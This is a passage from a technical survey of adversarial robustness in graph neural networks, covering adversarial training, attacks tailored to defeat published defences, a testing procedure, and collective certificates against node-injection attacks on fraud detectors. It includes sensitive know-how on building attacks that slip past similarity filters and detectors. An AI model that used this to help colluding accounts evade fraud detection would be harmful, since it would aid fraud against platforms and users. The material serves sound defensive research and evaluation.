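Gosch and colleagues therefore designed LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node, usually to half the node's number of edges. It builds on the block method of Geisler and colleagues. After each gradient step, it goes through the proposed changes from most to least promising and accepts a change only if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both nodes. Suppose the best proposals are to add the edges A–B, A–C and D–E, in that order, with a total budget of two changes and a limit of one per node. LR-BCD accepts A–B, skips A–C because A has no budget left, and accepts D–E.

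The total budget depends on the degrees of the nodes the attacker chooses, so LR-BCD can attack a target set directly. If twelve targets have four neighbours each, their degrees add up to 48, and a 25% budget allows six edge changes, which is a quarter of half that sum.

The table gives accuracies on Citeseer, in per cent, under attacks designed against each network with a budget of 25%. GPRGNN first processes each node's features separately, then mixes information from up to ten hops away, with a learned weight for each distance.

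| Network | Training | No attack | Attack with per-node limits | Attack with only a total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GCN | On attacks with per-node limits | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | On attacks with per-node limits | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | On attacks with only a total budget | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

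Adversarial training helped GPRGNN much more than it helped the GCN, probably because GPRGNN can learn to rely less on distant nodes. The adversarially trained GPRGNN also beat Soft Median, with little or no loss of accuracy on the unaltered graph. Each version of GPRGNN did best against the kind of attack it was trained on.

LR-BCD only changes edges between existing nodes, which is a problem for anyone who expects an attacker to inject new ones. It also limits the changes at each node to half the node's number of edges, rounded down. For a node with a single neighbour that limit is zero, so the attack never adds an edge there and the network is never trained on that case. An attacker who injects nodes might well target such nodes first. Injecting nodes around whole groups at every training step could prepare a network for coordinated injection, but Gosch and colleagues did not test this.

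### Why the attack has to fit the defence

A defence can look strong simply because the attack used to test it does not take it into account. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* They sorted 49 published defences by type and, before running any experiments, chose seven prominent ones, including GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Soft Median. They then designed attacks against each of the seven and compared them with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN, the usual test at the time.

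They scored each defence by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only accuracy above that of a network that ignores edges. Attacks designed against a defence lowered its score by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set. The worst was SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified approximation meant to leave out the attacker's changes. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% when the attacker could change only 2% of the edges.

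Against a filter like GCN-Jaccard, the attacker can search only among edges that the filter would keep. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working attack on GCN-Jaccard in about half an hour, and one on SVD-GCN in three days. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same general explanation, that most defences rely on some property that separates attack edges from genuine ones, and an attacker who knows the property can constrain the attack to preserve it.

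Filters can also mislead a gradient attack, because a deleted edge provides no gradient. This may have happened when MonTi trained on detectors that discard neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues switch off such components or replace them with smooth substitutes while searching for an attack, then test the attack against the complete defence.

The 40% figure doesn't carry over directly to injection attacks. Deleting edges was especially effective against GNNGuard and Soft Median, and an injection attacker can't do that. But an injection attacker can choose the new nodes' features, while the attacker in these tests could only change edges. The tests also covered single nodes and whole test sets, but not chosen groups of nodes.

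### Group-aware and recent defences

Choi and colleagues suggest two ways to protect fraud detectors from coordinated attacks, but test neither. One is to extend defences such as GNNGuard to look for signs of collusion, for example by examining how the neighbourhood around the targets divides into distinct groups. The other is to use adversarial training with generative models to produce detectors that take communities into account.

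Such a defence might look for the pattern in MonTi's attacks on YelpChi, which injected an average of 25 nodes to target about five reviews. Every new edge might pass a similarity filter, but 25 new nodes with nearly the same neighbours would be suspicious. The attacker could respond by linking each injected node to fewer targets, but this would weaken the attack or require more accounts. The main risk for the operator is false alarms, because customers of a newly opened restaurant may form a similar pattern.

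Defences from 2025 and 2026 mostly address other threats:

- *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) trains a detector of attack edges on graphs altered by projected gradient descent, and aims to transfer it to new graphs.
- *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a model to repair graphs after random edge changes, with the set of nodes fixed.
- *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) proposes a similarity filter that compares nodes by their language-model embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It raised accuracy significantly on PubMed, but under poisoning attacks on the edges that had no particular targets.
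- *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does cover injected nodes, but only when the attacker adds them before training.
- *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) criticises earlier graph-cleaning methods because they can't withstand several types of attack, which is also a reason not to assume that success against edge changes extends to injection.

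None of these results shows that a defence can protect a chosen set of targets from a joint injection attack on a trained network. An operator should treat this case as untested unless the developer reports testing it. Work on attacks does not settle the question either. *GraphTextack*, for example, leaves defences for networks that use language models to future work.

### A test procedure

A tester can compare a defended network with an undefended one as follows.

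1. **Keep the targets out of training.** Add them and their edges only afterwards, so that the network can't succeed by remembering the clean graph.

2. **Set up the baselines.** Train an undefended network and one that ignores edges, and tune them as carefully as the defended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that many defences did poorly with their published settings, so the defence needs tuning too.

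3. **Measure accuracy on the unaltered graph.** Include the share of honest accounts that each network wrongly flags. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the more accurate defences also tended to be more robust, so a large loss of accuracy isn't a necessary price for robustness.

4. **Reuse existing attacks.** Attack the undefended network and apply the altered graphs to the defended one. If this already succeeds, the defence has failed. Mujkanovic and colleagues published a collection of altered graphs for this purpose, but it covers only edge changes.

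5. **Design an attack against the defence.** For a similarity filter, allow only edges that would survive and add a similarity term. For an outlier detector, add its score to the set-level objective. For a median, use more injected nodes with less extreme features. For adversarial training, include kinds of attack that the trainer left out.

6. **Give every attack the same budget.** The limits on nodes, edges and features should be equal for both networks, and so should the search time and the number of restarts. Test several budgets. At each one, report the most damaging graph that any attack found within that budget, including graphs found with smaller ones. Otherwise, a failed search can make a network look more robust as the budget grows.

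7. **Count the targets and the bystanders.** Remove whatever the detector flags, classify the remaining nodes again, and count how many members of each group are still hidden. Then count the nearby bystanders whose predictions changed. Do the same without an attack, because a filter can harm bystanders on its own.

The counts from the last step can help readers interpret a success rate. Suppose a defence lowers the share of a twelve-account group that escapes detection from 90% to 60%, but also wrongly flags an extra 1% of 10,000 honest accounts. It catches three or four more of the group's accounts and wrongly flags 100 more honest ones.

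## Certifying how many targets keep their labels

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change certain predictions. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network or uses a method that nobody has invented yet. Most certificates for graph neural networks are sample-wise, which means each covers a single node. A collective certificate covers a whole target set and proves that at least a certain number of targets keep their labels when they all face the same altered graph.

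A target keeps its label if the attack doesn't change the network's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. If the network already classifies a fraudulent account as benign, a certificate for that account guarantees that it will still be misclassified under the attacks the certificate covers.

### What a node-by-node count leaves out

The simplest way to cover a target set is to certify each target separately and count the successes. Let $\mathcal B$ contain every altered graph within the budget, and let $s_t(G')$ be 1 if target $t$ keeps its label in $G'$ and 0 otherwise. Then

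$$\sum_{t\in T}\min_{G'\in\mathcal B}s_t(G')\ \le\ \min_{G'\in\mathcal B}\sum_{t\in T}s_t(G')$$

The left side is the most that sample-wise certificates can prove. It takes a separate minimum for each target, so the attacker can choose a new graph, and use the whole budget again, for every target. On the right, the attacker must choose one graph for all targets. The inequality holds because in any single graph, each $s_t$ is at least its own minimum.

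The node-by-node count is therefore safe but can be far too low. Suppose ten targets lie far apart and flipping any one of them takes three injected edges. If the attacker has exactly three edges, no target passes a sample-wise test, and the count is zero. But the attacker can flip only one target, so at least nine will keep their labels.

### Sharing a budget of feature changes

The first collective certificate came from Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. It starts from a sample-wise certificate for each target $t$, which gives the smallest number of feature changes, $p_t$, that it can't rule out as an attack. The collective certificate then asks how an attacker could best divide a total of $r$ changes among the nodes:

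$$\max_{b,\,m}\ \sum_{t\in T}m_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in R_t}b_i\ \ge\ p_t\,m_t,\qquad \sum_i b_i\le r$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of changes at node $i$, and $R_t$ is the receptive field of target $t$. $m_t$ can be 1 only if at least $p_t$ changes fall inside $R_t$. The maximum is the largest number of targets that can lose their guarantee at once, and all the others keep their labels.

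On Citeseer, this raised the average number of feature deletions that Schuchardt and colleagues could certify from 7.18 to 351.73. The average runs over all budgets, weighted by the share of nodes certified at each one, so it doesn't mean that every node withstands 351 deletions. If every node were safe up to 14 deletions and none beyond that, the average would be 7. The collective figure is so much higher because an attacker needs many deletions to reach every part of the graph. Each certificate took about 0.3 seconds, after some one-time preparation.

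The method can also account for a limit on how many nodes the attacker controls, which suits attacks such as MintA, where a group edits only its own domains. It works with different sample-wise certificates. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) describe one that bounds the values inside the network under all allowed feature changes, and note that it can serve as the basis for a collective certificate.

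Against injection attacks, the collective certificate proves no more than the node-by-node count, because $R_t$ has to contain every node that could influence the target in any allowed graph. The original receptive field is enough if the attacker can only change features or delete edges. But if the attacker can add edges, a single new edge can bring almost any node within two hops of the target, so every $R_t$ becomes the whole graph and each change counts against every target at once.

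### Deleting most of the graph at random

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* by making the injected edges the unknowns. With a limit of four edges, an injected node could link to any target, but not to all of them.

The certificate uses randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's prediction with a vote. The operator makes many random copies of the graph. In each copy, every edge is deleted with probability $p_e$, and every node is deleted with its edges with probability $p_n$. The network classifies the target in every copy, and the smoothed prediction is the class that wins most often. The certificate covers only this smoothed prediction, so an operator who runs the network without the vote has no guarantee.

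The deletions also remove most of what an attacker adds. A message from an injected node directly linked to a target arrives only if the injected node and the edge both survive, which has probability

$$q=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$$

A message that has to cross two edges arrives with probability $q^2$. If $e_t$ injected edges end at target $t$ and $s_t$ two-step paths lead to it from injected nodes, the probability that at least one message arrives is at most

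$$\varepsilon_t=1-(1-q)^{e_t}(1-q^2)^{s_t}$$

This formula treats the paths as independent. Paths that share an edge or a node tend to fail together, so the true probability can only be lower.

Lai and colleagues then assume the worst, that a single message from an injected node is enough to change the network's answer in that copy. The certificate therefore holds whatever features the attacker chooses, however extreme. Suppose the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$. The attack can lower the first share by at most $\varepsilon_t$ and raise the second by at most $\varepsilon_t$, so the label is stable if

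$$\varepsilon_t<\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}$$

Lai and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 100,000 copies, because the operator can't compute them exactly, and used cautious bounds with 99% confidence for each target. They did not correct for testing 100 targets together, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be well above 1%. The correction would widen each bound by less than 0.002.

### An example with direct edges

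Suppose $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$, and there are 100 targets, each with a gap of 0.5 between its two leading vote shares. A message from a directly linked injected node reaches the target with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If we ignore two-step paths, a target keeps its guarantee while $1-0.98^{e_t}$ is below 0.25. This value is 0.246 with 14 injected edges and 0.261 with 15, so the attacker needs 15 edges per target to remove its guarantee.

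An attacker with 140 injected nodes and four edges per node has 560 edges. Removing one target's guarantee takes at least 15 edges, and 37 × 15 = 555, so at most 37 of the 100 targets can lose their guarantee and the other 63 must keep their labels. A sample-wise certificate based on the same condition protects none of the 100, because it has to allow for all 140 injected nodes linking to whichever target it is checking.

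The 37 doesn't depend on the size of the target set, which matters a great deal for small groups. An attacker with the same budget could remove the guarantee from every member of a twelve-account group with only 180 edges. The collective certificate is more useful to such a group's opponent when the attacker has fewer nodes:

| Injected nodes, with 4 edges each | Accounts certified one by one | Accounts certified collectively |
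|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 |
| 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 |

If investigators can trace the whole group from one flagged account, they need only one of the twelve to stay flagged. Assuming the network flagged all twelve before the attack, the collective certificate guarantees this against up to 44 injected nodes, compared with 14 for the sample-wise one.

The collective certificate's advantage disappears if each injected node can have many edges. With twelve edges per node, 15 injected nodes could link to every account in the group, and neither certificate would protect any of them. MonTi's average budget on YelpChi works out to about 85 edges per injected node for a group of about five reviews, so a collective certificate would have no advantage there.

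### The integer program

With two-step paths included, finding the attacker's best plan is much harder. As in the first section, let $B_{jt}=1$ if injected node $j$ has an edge to existing node $t$, and $C_{ij}=1$ if injected nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked. If $c_t$ is the gap between the target's two leading vote shares, taking logarithms turns the condition for losing the guarantee into a sum:

$$\max_{B,\,C,\,m}\ \sum_{t\in T}m_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_t\ln\frac{1}{1-q}+s_t\ln\frac{1}{1-q^2}\ \ge\ m_t\ln\frac{1}{1-c_t/2}$$

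$$e_t=\sum_j B_{jt},\qquad s_t=\sum_{j,w}B_{jw}A_{wt}+\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}B_{jt},\qquad \sum_w B_{jw}+\sum_i C_{ij}\le\tau$$

The first sum in $s_t$ counts paths through the target's existing neighbours, and the second counts paths through other injected nodes. Each injected node may have at most $\tau$ edges. All the variables are 0 or 1. If the maximum is $M$, at least $|T|-M$ targets keep their labels.

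With deletion rates of 0.9 and 0.8, a two-step path survives with probability 0.0004, so about 50 such paths match one direct edge. They can still matter in a dense graph. An injected edge to an account that neighbours 100 targets creates 100 two-step paths, together equivalent to about two direct edges.

The program is NP-hard, and Lai and colleagues solved it exactly only for up to 12 injected nodes.

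### Why an approximate answer is still a proof

For larger budgets, the calculation allows the attacker to use fractions of edges, which turns the problem into a linear program that standard software can solve quickly. Every real attack is still allowed in this relaxed problem and removes the same number of guarantees. The relaxed maximum therefore can't be lower than the true one, so subtracting it from the number of targets never overstates how many are guaranteed to keep their labels.

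In the example with direct edges, the attacker needs 15 whole edges per target but only 14.24 in the relaxed problem. In the relaxed problem, an attacker with 560 edges can therefore remove the guarantee from 560/14.24 = 39.3 targets. This leaves 60.7, and since the number of stable targets must be whole, at least 61 are certain to keep their labels. The exact answer was 63.

The relaxation weakens the collective certificate more when the budget is small. With ten injected nodes, no target can receive more than ten direct edges, so all 100 targets are safe, which a sample-wise certificate proves. But the relaxed attacker can use the 40 edges to partly attack many targets and remove 2.8 guarantees, so the collective certificate covers only 98.

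The products $C_{ij}B_{jt}$ need special treatment because a linear program can't multiply two unknowns. The standard method replaces each product with a new variable $w$ and requires

$$0\le w,\qquad w\le C_{ij},\qquad w\le B_{jt},\qquad w\ge C_{ij}+B_{jt}-1$$

With whole edges, these conditions force $w$ to equal the product. With two half-edges, the product is 0.25, but $w$ can be as high as 0.5, which again favours the attacker.

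For 140 injected nodes and 100 targets, this takes nearly two million extra variables. Lai and colleagues' second relaxation needs only 14,000. It records the number of links each injected node has to other injected nodes, $z_j$, instead of tracking each link separately. It then replaces the product $z_jB_{jt}$ with a variable that can't exceed $z_j$ or $\tau B_{jt}$.

The second relaxation is also tighter. Suppose each injected node divides two of its four edges evenly among the other injected nodes and the other two evenly among 100 targets, so each target gets 0.02 of an edge. Multiplying gives 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 two-step paths through that node to each target. The second relaxation allows at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. The first allows 2, because it limits each of 139 small products separately and the excess adds up.

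### Results on Citeseer

Lai and colleagues tested the certificate on a GCN, using sets of 100 targets chosen at random from the nodes it classified correctly. Each injected node could have four edges. The table gives the percentage of targets certified, averaged over five sets.

| Deletion rates (edges, nodes) | Certificate | 20 injected nodes | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | Sample-wise | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
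| | Collective, first relaxation | 97.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| | Collective, second relaxation | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 81.2 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | Sample-wise | 100 | 99.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Collective, second relaxation | 95.0 | 89.2 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| 0.8, 0.7 | Sample-wise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Collective, second relaxation | 89.4 | 75.6 | 53.4 | 36.0 |

On Citeseer, with 140 injected nodes and the highest edge deletion rate, the sample-wise certificate protected none of the targets, while the collective one protected 73.0% or 81.2%, depending on the relaxation. The abstract describes this budget as 5% of the graph, but 140 is 6.6% of Citeseer's 2,110 nodes. It is 5% of Cora-ML, the other graph in the experiments.

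The 81.2% is close to the most this method can prove with these deletion rates. Even if all of a target's votes went to one class, 35 direct edges would remove its guarantee, or 34.3 in the relaxed problem. In the relaxed problem, an attacker with 560 edges could then remove 16.3 guarantees, so the method could not certify more than 83.7% of targets for any network.

At small budgets, the sample-wise certificate did better. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the relaxation, but that can't be the whole reason. With deletion rates of 0.7 and 0.9, 23 direct edges are enough to remove any target's guarantee under the condition above. An attacker with 50 injected nodes and 200 edges could do this to eight targets, so even an exact solution would certify at most 92%. The sample-wise certificate, which comes from an earlier paper, covered 99.0%, so it must use a tighter condition for each node.

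An operator can use both the sample-wise and the collective certificate, because they rely on the same smoothed network. Lai and colleagues suggest combining them. One way is to fix $m_t=0$ for every target that the sample-wise certificate covers, and count losses only among the remaining targets in the collective certificate.

### Accuracy, and the network that ignores edges

Deleting most of the graph also removes most of the genuine messages. The average Citeseer node has about 3.5 neighbours. With deletion rates of 0.9 and 0.8, it receives direct messages from at most 0.07 neighbours per copy on average, so in most copies the network has to classify the node from its own features.

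A network that ignores edges is an important baseline because no injection attack can change its predictions. Lai and colleagues left out deletion rates that made the smoothed network less accurate than such a baseline when neither was attacked. But under the worst attack, the smoothed network is guaranteed to be right only on the targets that it classified correctly before the attack and that the certificate covers.

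In the earlier tests of similarity filters, a network that ignored edges classified 65.55% of Citeseer nodes correctly. If 81.2% of a smoothed network's correct predictions are certified, it would need an accuracy of about 81% before the attack to guarantee that 65.55% of nodes stay correctly classified. None of the defended networks in those tests reached 76% on Citeseer. The data splits differ, but this rough comparison suggests that an operator who cares mainly about the worst case might do better with a network that ignores edges. The smoothed network makes more sense if attacks are rare and the edges clearly improve its ordinary accuracy.

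Smoothing can reduce accuracy even more when it adds edges. An earlier method certifies against new edges between existing nodes by randomly adding each possible edge with a probability such as 0.1. On Citeseer, that gives every node about 210 random neighbours. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 14.7% for this method when it certifies against up to 20 added edges. Citeseer has six classes, so a network could score about the same by giving every node the same label.

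*AuditVotes* recovers most of the loss in two steps. Before classifying each random copy, it removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adds edges between similar ones. This raised accuracy on Citeseer to 70.9%. It then discards votes in which the network had little confidence. With both steps, 72.6% of nodes were correctly classified and certified. The runtime rose by less than 1%.

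Unlike most tests of earlier certificates, this one also kept the test nodes out of the training graph. But *AuditVotes* certifies one target at a time, and only against changes to edges between existing nodes. Nobody has shown that the same repairs would work with Lai and colleagues' collective certificate for injected nodes.

### Larger graphs and deeper networks

Cora-ML and Citeseer both have fewer than 3,000 nodes. With the second relaxation, the linear program took about a minute for 100 targets and 140 injected nodes, and under three minutes for the full set of more than 1,500 test nodes. But the number of possible injected edges grows with both the size of the graph and the number of injected nodes. Injecting 5% as many nodes as PubMed already has would give about 19 million possible edges, compared with 295,000 for Citeseer with 140 injected nodes.

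Classifying the random copies takes longer than solving the program. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) reports that the sample-wise smoothing certificate with 50,000 copies took 28 minutes on Cora-ML and almost 17 hours on PubMed, where an ordinary GCN needed a fraction of a second.

The program above also covers only two-layer networks. With three layers, messages can travel along chains of three edges, and the program would have to multiply three unknowns. Lai and colleagues leave this case to future work.

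### Certificates without random copies

*AGNNCert* divides the graph into a fixed number of subgraphs instead of using random copies, and each subgraph gives one vote. It first splits every edge into two one-way edges. It then assigns all of a node's outgoing edges to the same subgraph using a hash function, which turns the node's identifier into an apparently random but repeatable number. An injected node can therefore send messages in only one subgraph, so it can change at most one of each target's votes, however many edges it has.

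If 70 of 100 subgraphs vote for "fraudulent" and 30 for "benign", an attacker must change about 20 votes to flip the prediction. A target can therefore withstand a number of injected nodes equal to half the difference between the two counts, apart from a possible adjustment for ties. This guarantee is certain, whereas one from smoothing has a small chance of error. The voting guarantee also covers edge changes, feature changes and deleted nodes.

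Li and Wang found that this certificate protected many more nodes than sample-wise smoothing when each injected node could have five edges. Certifying took 7 seconds on Cora-ML and 43 seconds on PubMed. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, it could withstand up to 50 changes, and accuracy fell from 72% to 68%.

The certificate is sample-wise, but this weakness matters less when there is no limit on edges. One injected node can link to every target and change one vote for each, so the attacker doesn't have to divide the budget among them. A collective certificate could still prove that somewhat more targets keep their labels, since flipping different targets may require changing votes in different subgraphs.

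Splitting the graph, like deleting most of it, leaves nodes with few neighbours. A target needs at least 400 votes to withstand 200 injected nodes, and with 400 subgraphs the average Cora-ML node has only 0.014 neighbours in each. It is therefore worth comparing the guaranteed accuracy of such a certificate with that of a network that ignores edges before relying on it.

### If the attack comes before training

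Lai and colleagues' collective certificate and *AGNNCert* cover only evasion attacks. Retraining the network on a graph that contains the injected nodes changes its parameters, so the old certificate no longer applies. Many platforms retrain regularly, so an operator would have to remove the injected nodes first or use a certificate that covers poisoning attacks.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* adapts the voting method to this case by training a separate classifier on each set of subgraphs. An injected node that can send messages in only one subgraph can corrupt only one classifier, so the other classifiers' votes don't change.

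In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked that method's guarantees against changed edges. They found them worse than the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, and they call such guarantees vacuous. On Cora-ML, they found that dividing the edges among more than 50 subgraphs left almost no connections for a network to learn from.

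Their own method trains a first network on each sparse subgraph, adds edges between nodes that it confidently places in the same class, and trains a second network on the result. Accuracy without an attack returned to about 70–80%, and certified accuracy was higher than that of the baseline that ignores edges. The method covers changes to labels and to edges between existing nodes, but not injected nodes. Adding the edges is also too computationally demanding for a graph as large as ogbn-arxiv.

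Gosch and colleagues describe the 2024 collective certificate for injection as a poisoning certificate, but Lai and colleagues state that it covers only attacks after training. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on it for a network that retrains on the altered graph.
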